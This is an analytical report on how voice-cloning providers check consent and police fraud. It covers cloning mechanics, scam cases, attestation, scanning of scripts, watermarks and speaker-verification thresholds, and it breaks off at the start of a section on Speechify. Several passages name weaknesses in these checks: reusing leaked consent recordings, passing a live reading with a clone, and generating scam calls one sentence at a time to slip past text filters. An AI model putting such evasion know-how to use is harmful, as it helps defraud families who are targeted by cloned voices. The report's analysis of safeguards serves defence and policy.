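# How voice cloning providers separate legitimate from deceptive use

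## How voice cloning works and what a provider can see

Voice cloning uses a machine-learning model to produce new speech that sounds like a particular real person. Current models need only seconds of recorded speech to make a clone of someone's voice. Companies such as ElevenLabs and OpenAI offer cloning as an online service, where a customer uploads a recording and then types what the clone should say. Authors use clones to narrate audiobooks, and people with illnesses that destroy speech use them to keep their own voice. Criminals use them to phone parents in the voice of their child. Each provider therefore has to decide, with very little information, whose voice a customer may clone and what proof to ask for.

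### From a recording to a voice

A text-to-speech model turns written words into audio. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how one such model, which the company was then testing with a few partners, copies a voice. The model first trains on recordings paired with transcripts, learning to predict the sounds a speaker will most probably make for a given text, across different voices, accents and speaking styles.

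The copying happens later, when a customer uses the model. The customer supplies 15 seconds of someone's speech, a transcript of that sample, and the new text. Voice Engine starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until what remains is close to how that speaker would say the text. The sample guides this process but does not change the model.

The way engineers feed the reference recording into the model affects the result. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish model that the company PatientDesk AI built for telephone assistants and narration. The team first gave the model the reference recording and its transcript as the opening of the speech, which the model then continued. Users complained of skipped words, silent gaps and loops. The team then gave the model only the audio, as a guide to the voice. Over 200 test runs, the share of skipped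 words fell from 21.9% to 1.7%, and on clean recordings the likeness to the speaker stayed the same.

### Instant and professional clones

An instant clone is made from a short reference recording, with no training on the new voice. For a professional clone, the provider trains the model, or a small add-on to it, on minutes or hours of one person's speech. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* makes the same distinction, stating that professional cloning modifies the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and instant cloning does not.

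How much speech an instant clone needs depends on the model and on how the researchers measure likeness. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), software scored how similar clones were to the real speaker. The score dropped sharply when the reference was shorter than 2 seconds, and stopped improving beyond about 4 seconds. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), average ratings for likeness, out of five, were only slightly higher for clones made from 8 seconds of speech (4.03) than for those made from 2 (3.87). Saygili and colleagues tested references from 5 to 120 seconds and found the best results at 20 to 30. Longer references gave worse results, and a speech recogniser got nearly half the characters wrong on clones made from 60 seconds of speech.

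Commercial services set similar limits. OpenAI accepts samples of up to 60 seconds. For GPT-Live, its model for spoken conversation, it asks for 10 to 60 seconds, including at least 5 seconds of speech. The table compares the figures for Alania-2 with those ElevenLabs gives its customers.

| Clone | Speech needed | What the provider does | Ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alania-2, instant | 3–30 seconds, best at 20–30 | Uses it as a reference | At once |
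| ElevenLabs, instant | At least 10 seconds, ideally 1–2 minutes | Uses it as a reference | At once |
| Alania-2, professional | 1–5 minutes | Trains a small add-on to the model | 3–4.5 minutes |
| ElevenLabs, professional | 30–180 minutes | Trains the model on the voice | Usually 3–6 hours |

Thirty minutes of clean speech from a private person is hard to get without their help, but ten seconds is not, because a voicemail greeting or a holiday video on a public account might be enough. Instant clones are therefore the harder kind to police.

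The extra audio does produce a closer copy. For four speakers, Saygili and colleagues measured an average similarity to the real voice of 0.66 for instant clones and 0.77 for professional ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But one speaker's professional clone scored lower after training on 580 seconds of speech than after training on 78, and the team suspects that matching the recording session mattered more than the amount of speech. ElevenLabs warns that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when the text calls for strong emotion, and that instant cloning can fail on unusual voices and accents. It describes the professional clones it sells as "virtually indistinguishable from the original voice".

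Instant clones are good enough to fool strangers. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service and played listeners pairs of short clips. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. A separate group of 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified the clones 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

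Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones can sound as real as recordings of people. They first removed breaths and glitches from both the clones and the recordings, which may have made the clones sound more realistic. Both studies used voices that the listeners had no reason to know. A mother may be better at recognizing a clone of her own daughter's voice, though perhaps not if the line is bad and the daughter seems to be crying. Both studies used ElevenLabs models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate how convincing clones are now.

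### What people use clones for

Most legitimate uses are ordinary commercial ones. *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, Limebear's guide for ElevenLabs customers, lists authors who narrate their whole catalogue without studio sessions, game studios that need dialogue at scale, and advertisers who want one voice for a campaign in several languages. Podcasters use an instant clone to fix a sentence they misspoke. Voice actors can license a clone and take on more jobs than they could record themselves. People who expect to lose their speech can have their voice cloned beforehand, which is called voice banking.

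The deceptive uses mostly exploit trust in a familiar voice. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a US Senate panel in 2023 about a crying caller who posed as his son and said he was in jail after a car accident with a pregnant woman. A man posing as the son's lawyer then asked for money by wire. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*, Schildhorn avoided sending it only because his real son called first. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported a more recent version of the scam and an expert's advice that every family agree on a safe word.

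Other impostors use the voice of someone with authority. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was behind the call and that a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, whose instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month. Kramer later received a $6 million fine. Criminals also clone the voices of celebrities and chief executives to fake endorsements of investment schemes, and use cloned voices to ask a company's staff for wire payments.

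### The fraud figures

Nobody knows how much money people lose to scams that use cloned voices. In the latest official US count, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than 1 million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year. In a separate release, the FTC attributed about $920 million of those losses to people posing as the government. These totals cover every kind of impostor on every channel and do not separate out cloned voices. For example, part of a 40% jump in reports of government impostors came from text messages about unpaid road tolls.

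The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, records 22,364 complaints that mention AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams account for $632 million of that. The AI category covers chatbot-written messages and fake profiles as well as voices. The closest it has to a figure for cloned voices is the loss of just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller mimics a relative in trouble. AI-related complaints about fake officials add $7.1 million, compared with $798 million for government impersonation as a whole.

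Those small numbers are weak evidence that the problem is small. A complaint counts as AI-related only if somebody recognised or suspected AI, and the FBI thinks many victims do not realise AI may have been involved. The family-emergency scam is older than cloning, and a frightened grandparent cannot easily tell a cloned voice from an accomplice pretending to be a crying relative. Some clones therefore go uncounted, and some human impersonations may be counted as AI. Without a reliable baseline, it is very hard to show that any provider's safeguards have reduced fraud.

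### What the provider has in front of it

Three people might upload the same minute of a woman's speech, taken from a video she posted online. The woman might use it to narrate her own book, her husband might upload it at her request after she has lost her voice to surgery, and a stranger might use it to call her parents while pretending to be her. The provider receives the same audio in all three cases, and most likely the same ticked consent box.

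At that moment the provider has an audio file, an account and the user's claim to have permission. A fraudster can make that claim as easily as anyone else, and the file doesn't show whether it is true. Saygili and colleagues check each saved reference for background noise, echo, clipping and an implausible transcript, but a stolen recording can pass all of these checks. The account may have a payment card and a history, or it may be new. It is more useful after the cloned audio is generated, because ElevenLabs can trace any audio its models generate to the user responsible, but by then a victim may have already sent money.

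A provider can ask for more, such as a live reading by the speaker. Even then, ElevenLabs concedes that its check cannot guarantee the recording belongs to the requester, "only that the requester was present and actively participating".

### Consent and honesty

A speaker's consent to cloning is separate from honesty toward listeners, which depends on whether they come away with a false belief about who is talking. OpenAI required its Voice Engine partners to get the original speaker's explicit approval and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. In its current service, customers can also create a voice from a written description. They don't need consent in that case because no real speaker is being copied, but they must still tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated.

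A cloned voice can deceive listeners even with the speaker's full consent. If an actor agrees to have her voice cloned for advertisements, and the advertiser uses the clone to voice a "satisfied patient" who does not exist, the clone would still pass every consent check.

A voice can also be cloned without clear consent and without deceiving anyone. Saygili and colleagues ran their cloning tests partly on consenting contributors and partly on speakers from FLEURS, a public collection of recorded speech. Those speakers agreed to be recorded and may never have thought about cloning, but clones made only for software to score mislead nobody. Parody is less clear-cut. Recorded Future's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023) found cloned public figures in both comic and malicious material. When Elon Musk shared a fake advertisement in Kamala Harris's voice in July 2024, people argued over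 which kind it was.

Providers still mostly check consent, because they can ask about it when the request comes in, while any deception happens later, on a phone call they cannot hear. They can read the text that a customer submits, but "Mum, I've had an accident" could be a line from a radio play. They therefore use consent as a proxy for honesty. This works fairly well against the family-emergency scam, because a scammer will hardly ever have the child's agreement, but it doesn't help when the speaker is complicit.

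### Two kinds of error

Any consent check can accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or reject the genuine speaker (a false rejection). If the check compares a similarity score with a cut-off, a stricter cut-off reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

A false acceptance can hurt someone who has never heard of the provider, while a false rejection hurts a customer, who can at least complain. For most customers this is a nuisance, but it can be much worse for someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, because their current voice may no longer match the old recordings they want to clone. Accepting the advertiser with the invented patient is neither error, because the speaker did agree.

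Providers use five main approaches, and many combine several. Some ask users to attest that they have the right to clone the voice. Others require the speaker to prove consent by recording an agreement or reading out a phrase that the software compares with the sample. Some restrict who can use the tool, as OpenAI does by limiting voices made from recordings to eligible customers. Some block certain voices, chiefly those of politicians and celebrities, whatever the user claims. Finally, some have staff manually review requests from people losing their speech, who may fail an automatic check.

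## Trusting the user's word and policing misuse

The least strict of the five approaches is attestation. Before making a clone, the user ticks a box or presses a button to state that they have the right to copy the voice, and the provider does not check whether this is true. If the clone later turns up in a scam or a hateful video, the provider looks for the account that made it and closes it.

The user's promise tells an honest customer what the rule is and gives the provider clear grounds for a ban. Many companies have asked for little more. In April 2026 letters to four voice companies, Senator Maggie Hassan cited a 2024 investigation by the news outlet Proof, which found that most of eight cloning platforms made little or no attempt to establish consent (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Consumer Reports counted ElevenLabs among the companies with no meaningful barrier, according to Biometric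 Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

### The abuse of January 2023

In January 2023, ElevenLabs let free accounts use a test version of its cloning tool. Users could upload a one-minute clip of a voice and have the clone read up to 2,500 characters of text. Posters on 4chan, an anonymous message board, used it to make celebrities say racist and homophobic things. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* reports that two clips spread especially widely, one with a clone of the actress Emma Watson's voice reading from *Mein Kampf* and one with a clone of Joe Biden's announcing that American troops would go to Ukraine. In another, a voice like commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

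ElevenLabs responded on Twitter that it could already trace any clip to a user, and that the malicious ones came from "free anonymous accounts". Tracing that weekend therefore led to accounts with no names attached. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), the company considered asking for payment details or full identity documents before cloning, and having staff check every cloning request by hand.

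Within days ElevenLabs chose to require payment details. It immediately removed cloning from free accounts, began banning the offenders and promised a tool that would let anyone check whether a clip came from ElevenLabs. It expected to release the tool the following week, but the public version arrived in June. ElevenLabs admitted that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse" but argued that it would make users less anonymous and more careful. It also suggested making users read a sample prompt aloud instead of uploading any file they liked, and later built a similar check for professional clones.

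### What an instant clone requires in late 2026

The rules for instant clones have changed less. Under ElevenLabs' current customer guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, customers upload or record audio, name the voice, confirm that they have "the right and consent to clone the voice", and save. The speaker does not have to do anything. ElevenLabs' *Create IVC voice*, the instructions for developers who make clones from their own software, requires only a name and audio files and shows no field for consent. Developers presumably promise that they have consent by accepting the terms when they open an account.

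The customer also needs a paid plan. The cheapest one with instant cloning cost $6 a month in November, according to the software company Fora Soft (2026). ElevenLabs screens each uploaded sample against its list of public figures' voices.

It is unclear whether ElevenLabs ever requires more than the user's word for instant clones. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026, updated in October) lists a "Voice CAPTCHA" that compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a new script, but does not specify which clones need it. ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions such verification only for professional clones. However, Tessl's *Instant Voice Cloning (IVC)*, a third party's copy of the developer documentation, includes a flag that marks an instant clone as needing verification before use. The most likely explanation is that ElevenLabs accepts the user's word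 for most instant clones and requires a live reading for some, but has not published which ones.

In an older guide, ElevenLabs explained that it checks the speaker for professional clones because of their high fidelity. For instant clones, the security measures it listed included the imperfect match to the original voice and a bar on other customers using the clone. The imperfect match now offers much less protection, since the listeners Barrington and colleagues tested usually took an instant clone for the real person. The bar on other customers stops a stolen voice from spreading through ElevenLabs' library, but a scammer only needs it in his own account.

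### How the policing works

Payment details can help providers screen users before they clone a voice. ElevenLabs wrote in *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) that it uses contact and payment information at signup to block accounts linked to fraud or high-risk places. A card also gives investigators a lead, unless it is stolen. Some competitors collected less information. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general about the voice company Speechify. According to the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify required only an email address to open an account, although cloning required a paid plan.

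ElevenLabs also uses automated systems to scan for child sexual abuse, hate speech, scams and fraud. These systems can block some requests before the audio is generated, and they flag other material afterwards for staff to review.

The complaint against Speechify illustrates what happens without such scanning. It describes tests in which Speechify's voices, both cloned and ready-made, read out every well-known scam script entered, including ones about a parcel held back over a $1.45 fee, a boss who urgently needs gift cards, and a weeping grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. In another test, a voice cloned from a Biden speech repeated the New Hampshire robocall.

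A filter should catch the parcel message fairly easily, since few honest customers need a voice that asks strangers for card details over an unpaid fee. The grandchild call is harder to catch because a bank might want the same lines for its fraud training. A careful scammer could also generate the call one sentence at a time, and no filter would flag "Grandma, is that you?" on its own. Some tools now convert the user's own speech into another voice during a live call, so the provider has no script to check in advance and would have to transcribe and judge the speech as it happens.

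Human moderators deal with what the software flags. The only staffing figure ElevenLabs has given dates from January 2024, when its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that five of its 40 employees handled moderation. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If 1% of that was harmful, listening to it would have taken roughly 8,800 hours, about what five people work in a year. The moderators would have had no time to search the other 99% for abuse, so the company would have had to rely on software or outside reports to find it.

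ElevenLabs describes tracing a clip as instant, but someone must first suspect that ElevenLabs made the clip and send it to the company. The public classifier, which estimates whether a recording came from the company's models, is meant to help with this.

ElevenLabs' classifier failed to flag the original phone recording of the Biden robocall. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*, ran the recording through the classifier and got a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. After the security company Pindrop removed the background noise and silence, the classifier gave a likelihood of 84%. Pindrop had reached its own conclusion by comparing the call with samples from more than 100 speech systems. ElevenLabs learned of this finding, traced the clip and suspended the account, days after the calls had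 gone out.

ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* now describes the classifier as a legacy tool. When the classifier attributes a file to ElevenLabs, it is right 99% of the time, and it recognises 80% of the files that ElevenLabs made. Both figures apply only to unmodified files, so they don't cover recordings of phone calls, which are heavily modified.

The replacement is a watermark, a pattern that people cannot hear but a detector can pick up. Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* reports that the mark survives trimming, speed changes, compression and file conversion. It reports a high detection rate without giving a figure and does not mention phone calls. The roll-out began in June 2026 with text-to-speech from free users, who cannot clone voices. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* adds that the first phase also covered some paid features and that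 the company planned to reach every plan during July. Older audio carries no mark. The public can use the detector to identify a clip as coming from ElevenLabs, but only the company can connect it to a customer.

Once ElevenLabs identifies the account, it can remove the voice, put the user on probation or ban them. It may also report the user to the police. The October 2026 version of its *Prohibited Use Policy* treats a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation and gives users a right of appeal. Hassan asked how the company stops a banned user from coming back, a fair question because a new account costs $6 and needs a different card.

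### The case for taking the user's word

An author's estate may own hours of him reading his own books and have every right to license a new reading. A broadcaster may have signed contracts for every voice in its archive. But neither can have the speaker read a sentence into a microphone. ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* rules this out even if the other person consents. That person must make the clone on their own account and share it. A living narrator can do this in an afternoon, but a dead one can't, so an estate is left with the instant clone and its confirmation. People who have lost their speech face a similar obstacle.

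This is a good argument for an exception, but a weaker one for letting everybody skip the proof. A provider could demand a live reading by default and have staff examine the will or licence of anyone who cannot supply one. That would cost money, make estates wait, and sometimes require staff to judge documents they cannot verify, but it would involve far fewer manual checks than the review of every request that ElevenLabs considered in 2023.

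The other worry is that friction will drive users away. ElevenLabs says it aims for the most friction for bad actors and a "seamless experience" for everyone else, but it concedes that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users and miss bad actors. A customer who dislikes a check can go to a laxer company or download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on their own computer. Someone running such a model has no account to ban, and nobody scans the text. A scammer who stays with ElevenLabs at least leaves payment details and a record of what he generated. Leaving is a realistic option, because researchers at the security company NCC Group, quoted in Hassan's letters, found that even people with limited skills and money can get the tools for real-time cloning.

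How many would leave is unknown, and the 4chan episode suggests that plenty of abusers use whatever is easiest. Speechify has since accepted the friction, at least for developers. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, on 23 September 2026 it stopped accepting a name and an email address alone as evidence of consent. The speaker must now read out a phrase that Speechify supplies. In *Voice cloning consent*, Speechify sums up the change as "verification is replacing assertion". The change came two months after the complaint, though Speechify may have planned it earlier.

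The best argument for this approach is that most of the harm comes from what the voice says. A podcaster who clones her co-host's voice to repair a sentence without asking him breaks the rule but does little harm. The parcel scam works in any voice. In his letter to ElevenLabs, Hassan cited the "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices" in its library, which a romance scammer could use without cloning anyone. Requiring proof of consent would not prevent these scams or stop the advertiser with the invented patient, but scanning the text might.

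But a provider can both scan text and check consent, so the argument mostly supports moderation and does little to show that a consent check is unnecessary. It also applies poorly to the family-emergency scam, where the words are ordinary and the familiar voice persuades the victim.

### Calls that nobody reports

Policing misuse after the event depends on someone noticing it. Journalists found the celebrity clips of 2023 on a public message board. The Biden robocall reached thousands of people, and New Hampshire's attorney general had a recording to distribute. A scam call to one grandmother usually leaves no recording. She may never learn that the voice was synthetic, and even if she does, she is unlikely to have heard of ElevenLabs.

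Hassan's letters describe such cases from the victims' side. In 2025 a New York man went to prison for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim remembered "my son's voice full of terror". The year before, police in Merrimack County investigated dozens of similar calls, and one resident paid $5,000. The letters do not identify the software used in any of these calls, even those that led to the conviction, and a victim who does not know which software was used has no company to complain to.

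ElevenLabs has a complaint form for people whose voice someone has used without permission. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes another form, for reporting illegal content, that anyone can fill in without an account. Both forms mainly help people who already know both that a clone exists and who made it.

This also limits what the company can learn from its own experience. Staniszewski told Bloomberg in 2024 that 99% of the uses "we are seeing" were positive. A faked distress call is a few seconds of ordinary-sounding speech, so it would have looked like a positive use unless a filter caught it or a victim complained.

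The best reply is that if the scanning system recognises the bail script and refuses to voice it, nobody has to report anything. The watermark may also help when a family or bank has a recording. ElevenLabs also shares its models with Reality Defender, a company that detects fake voices in real time for large businesses and governments. Ordinary households don't have that protection, so they depend almost entirely on scanning to catch scam scripts, and ElevenLabs has published no measure of how often it does.

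### The missing figures

Hassan asked for this kind of number in letters to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. She wanted to know how many users each company had banned for scams, how many attempts there had been to clone a voice without consent, and how many of those attempts the company caught before the clone existed and how many only afterwards. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reported that an ElevenLabs spokesperson said the company has "a comprehensive set of safeguards" but gave no numbers. The other three companies did not immediately respond. No figures appear to have become public since.

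ElevenLabs states that it publishes the moderation transparency reports that European law requires, but no figures from them seem to be publicly available, including counts of bans, traced clips or blocked requests. Other AI companies publish some of these figures. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, for example, lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026.

A ban count alone would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more abuse or better detection. The split Hassan asked for, between clones stopped in advance and clones found later, would better show whether ElevenLabs catches misuse in time, but it would omit every clone the company never noticed.

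## Making the speaker prove consent

A provider can ask the speaker to read a sentence aloud instead of taking the customer's word that the speaker consented. Software then checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the recording the customer wants to clone. If the check works, it prevents a stolen voice from being cloned. Most large providers now run some version of this check on at least one cloning product, but the versions differ a lot, and some would accept a consent recording that is months old.

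### The steps of the check

The provider first issues a phrase, either a fixed consent statement used for every customer or a challenge phrase that software generates for one request and that soon expires. The speaker records themselves reading it. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and the system compares the transcript with the issued phrase. If the words match, another model compares the voice in the recording with the voice in the customer's sample.

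Leaving out any step of the consent check would make it easy to cheat. If the provider didn't require a set phrase, a customer could send two clips from the same stolen video, and the voices would match. If it required a phrase but didn't check the words, any clip of the victim talking would pass. If it didn't compare the voices, the customer could record the phrase in their own voice and submit a stranger's voice as the sample.

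In July 2026 tests, the Consumer Federation of America found that Speechify's consumer products showed users a script to read before cloning a voice, but accepted a recording of any words. Users could also skip the script by uploading an audio file. The group called this deceptive because people who see the script will assume Speechify checks that the speaker read it.

### Comparing two voices

To match speakers, a provider uses a model trained to tell people apart by voice. The model turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. Two recordings of one person produce similar lists, even if the person says different things. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning like "deep" or "nasal".

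The usual measure of how similar two embeddings are is their cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b, each with n numbers, it is:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each list can be thought of as an arrow in space, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows so that only their directions affect the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a score of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

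Suppose each recording is represented by just three numbers, to keep the arithmetic short. The customer's sample gives (1, 2, 2) and the reading of the phrase gives (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each list has a length of √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. If a different person's reading gives (2, −2, 1), the sum is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

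Two recordings of one person never match perfectly, because the microphone, the room, the speaker's mood or a cold can all change the sound. So the provider picks a threshold and accepts any reading that scores at or above it. Suppose five genuine speakers score 0.42, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.74 against their own samples, and five impostors score 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.34 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.45, one genuine speaker fails and one impostor passes. At 0.30, all the genuine speakers pass, but so do two impostors. At 0.60, all the impostors fail, but so do two genuine speakers.

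The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor scores at or above the threshold, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine scores below it. Reducing both requires a better model or cleaner recordings, so that the two groups of scores overlap less.

Researchers often sum up a model by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, reports that one widely used model has an equal error rate of 0.81% on VoxCeleb, a standard collection of celebrity speech. But another team tested the same model on ten voice actresses who each performed five character styles. The equal error rate was 2.60% when the two clips being compared were in the same style and 25.10% when the styles differed, so in the second case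 the model rejected about a quarter of the pairs from the same speaker and accepted about a quarter of the pairs from different speakers.

This matters because voice actors are natural customers for cloning. A narrator who uploads an hour of himself voicing a growling villain, then reads the consent phrase in his everyday voice, might well fail the check. Milder changes in style reduce the similarity less. When Saygili and colleagues prompted their Turkish model to speak in a particular style, the similarity to the same voice speaking plainly fell from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80, which is still high.

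### The Alania-2 figures

Saygili and colleagues describe their own check, which PatientDesk AI requires for professional clones made with Alania-2. The browser shows the speaker a random Turkish sentence, drawn from about three million combinations, and the speaker has 15 minutes to read it aloud. A fraudster is therefore very unlikely to have an old recording of the victim saying that sentence. The company's speech recogniser must recognise the sentence, and the reading must score at least 0.45 for similarity to the voice in the uploaded recordings. In a live test, a different person's reading scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

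The team tested the threshold on recordings of 13 consenting speakers, comparing 84 same-speaker pairs and 2,460 different-speaker pairs. At a threshold of 0.45, the check rejects 0.5% of the same-speaker pairs and accepts 0.45% of the different-speaker pairs.

The first of these figures, 0.5%, is much less certain than it looks. One rejection in 84 is 1.2%, so no whole number of rejections gives 0.5%. The team probably estimated it from a curve fitted to the scores, though the paper includes no explanation. Even if the check rejected none of the 84 pairs, a true rejection rate of up to about 3.5% would be consistent with the data. The figure also covers only the voice comparison. The check turns away a genuine speaker if the recogniser mishears the sentence, and the paper gives no rate for that.

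The acceptance figure works out at 11 of the 2,460 pairs. The sample is less varied than that total suggests, because 13 people can form only 78 different combinations of two, and each combination appears about 30 times on average. All 11 errors might come from two people who sound alike. Such a small group may also include no siblings, or no parent and adult child. Close relatives are harder to tell apart and more likely to have recordings of each other.

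At a threshold of 0.45, the check accepts impostors and rejects genuine customers at almost the same rate, but a provider has no particular reason to make those rates equal. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a clone and 100 of them are impostors. At the published rates, the check would accept about one impostor in every two such batches and reject about 50 genuine customers in each. If those customers only have to read another sentence, while an accepted impostor may take thousands of dollars from a family, a higher threshold would probably be better. It would be worse for anyone whose voice keeps failing the check, including people with impaired speech.

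The test's biggest limitation is that its impostors were other people speaking in their own voices. A real fraudster would more likely play a clone of the victim, and Alania-2's own clones average between 0.56 and 0.77 when compared with the real speaker, well above the threshold. The company's software refuses to voice any challenge sentence that is still pending, but this doesn't stop a fraudster from using another company's model.

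Instant clones on Alania-2 skip the whole check and require only the user's statement. The team lists live verification for these clones among its next steps.

### Fixed statements

A consent recording can show that the speaker is taking part now and that they agree to be cloned. A recording of a random sentence shows only that they are taking part. PatientDesk AI, which uses a random sentence, asks the customer separately to state that the speaker agrees. Several larger companies instead ask for a fixed statement of consent, which spells out the agreement but doesn't show when the speaker recorded it.

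OpenAI publishes a one-sentence consent script in each of 16 languages. In English, the speaker declares "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. The customer uploads this recording and then a separate voice sample, and OpenAI rejects the request if the speakers don't match. One consent recording can be used for several clones of the same person. Any departure from the script makes the check fail. The Spanish script begins with the masculine "Soy el propietario", so by OpenAI's rule a woman who said "Soy la propietaria" would fail.

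Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* uses almost the same consent sentence as OpenAI, with Google's name substituted, in 25 languages. The consent recording and the voice sample can each last up to ten seconds, and customers may not write their own script. The documentation doesn't mention checking that both recordings are of the same person. If Google doesn't check, a customer could read the sentence himself and submit a sample of someone else's voice. Google may run this check without documenting it, or it may rely on choosing its customers, since the product is in private preview.

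A fixed consent phrase sent as a file doesn't prove liveness, because nothing in the file shows when or for whom the speaker recorded it. If an actress records OpenAI's consent sentence for an advertising agency and the file leaks, any other customer with access to OpenAI's voice cloning could upload it with a clip of her voice. The words would be correct, and the voices would match because both recordings are of her.

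Microsoft reduces this risk by putting names in the statement. For its "personal voice" product, the speaker gives their first and last name and says they are aware that a named company will use recordings of their voice to create and use a synthetic version of it. The customer types in the speaker's and company's names, which must match the recording, and the statement must be in the same language as the voice sample. Microsoft also checks that the same person speaks in both. If the actress's file named one agency, another agency could not use it without editing the audio or posing as the first.

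Microsoft lets the speaker record the consent statement in its web portal but also accepts a recording made earlier. The names in the statement limit who can reuse the recording, but the customer named there could still use it long after the speaker had changed their mind.

### Fresh phrases and live readings

Accepting uploaded audio is less risky when the provider has just written the phrase the speaker must read. If the provider wrote it five minutes ago, any recording of it is less than five minutes old, whether it was uploaded or recorded live. The recording could still be synthetic.

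ElevenLabs has speakers read a new phrase to verify professional clones. According to an older post introducing the product, the user uploads voice data, then has 10 seconds to read a text prompt aloud, with five attempts allowed. The software compares the reading with the uploads. The time limit makes it harder to prepare a fake, though it would also make verification harder for people who speak slowly. ElevenLabs' developer instructions, *Verify PVC verification captcha*, have the customer's program submit the reading as an audio file.

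Extra attempts help honest speakers, but they also help impostors. If each attempt by an impostor had the 0.45% chance of success that Saygili and colleagues measured, and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give about a 2.2% chance. But the attempts are not independent. An impostor who sounds very like the victim might succeed on the second try, while one who sounds nothing like her could fail every time. A genuine speaker may also fail every time if the uploads came from a different microphone or from 20 years earlier.

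People who use up their verification attempts can try again after 24 hours, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*. They can also ask support staff to review the case, who reset the attempts if everything seems correct. The page advises users to make the microphone recording sound like the uploaded audio. Developers can request manual verification by sending documents and a written explanation, as ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* describes.

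Staff who listen to a voice may not judge it much better than software does. Kato describes a study in which 798 regular viewers of an online performer judged whether two clips of acted speech came from the same person. When one clip was the performer's and the other was someone else's, 56% said they came from the same person. Kato's software easily told such pairs apart. The study used only one performer and one trial per condition, but it suggests that manual reviewers may do better to check documents than to listen.

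xAI demands a live reading in its console, the website where customers manage their voices. As xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement explains, the speaker reads a verification phrase while the software transcribes it in real time. The software then compares the speaker embedding of that clip with the embedding of the full recording. The announcement promises that "every custom voice" goes through both stages and that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording.

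The company's developer documentation, also titled *Custom Voices* and updated in October 2026, describes a different process for enterprise customers, whose software can send an audio file of up to 120 seconds and get a cloned voice back. The file is the only required field, and the documentation mentions no passphrase or consent recording. The company might check consent in a step the documentation leaves out, but the simplest reading is that it trusts enterprise customers, who need a contract to use this route, to have obtained consent themselves. If so, the announcement's promise is true only of the console.

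The passphrase in xAI's demonstration is "My voice is my key". A victim might say this without realizing that a scammer is about to clone her voice. The scammer could, for example, pretend to be setting up voice login for her bank account. A sentence that mentions cloning would at least warn her.

### Speechify's change of September 2026

Speechify promised in an older version of its developer guide, *Voice Cloning API*, that "a voice is only ever cloned with authorization", but its method at the time required only a name and an email address.

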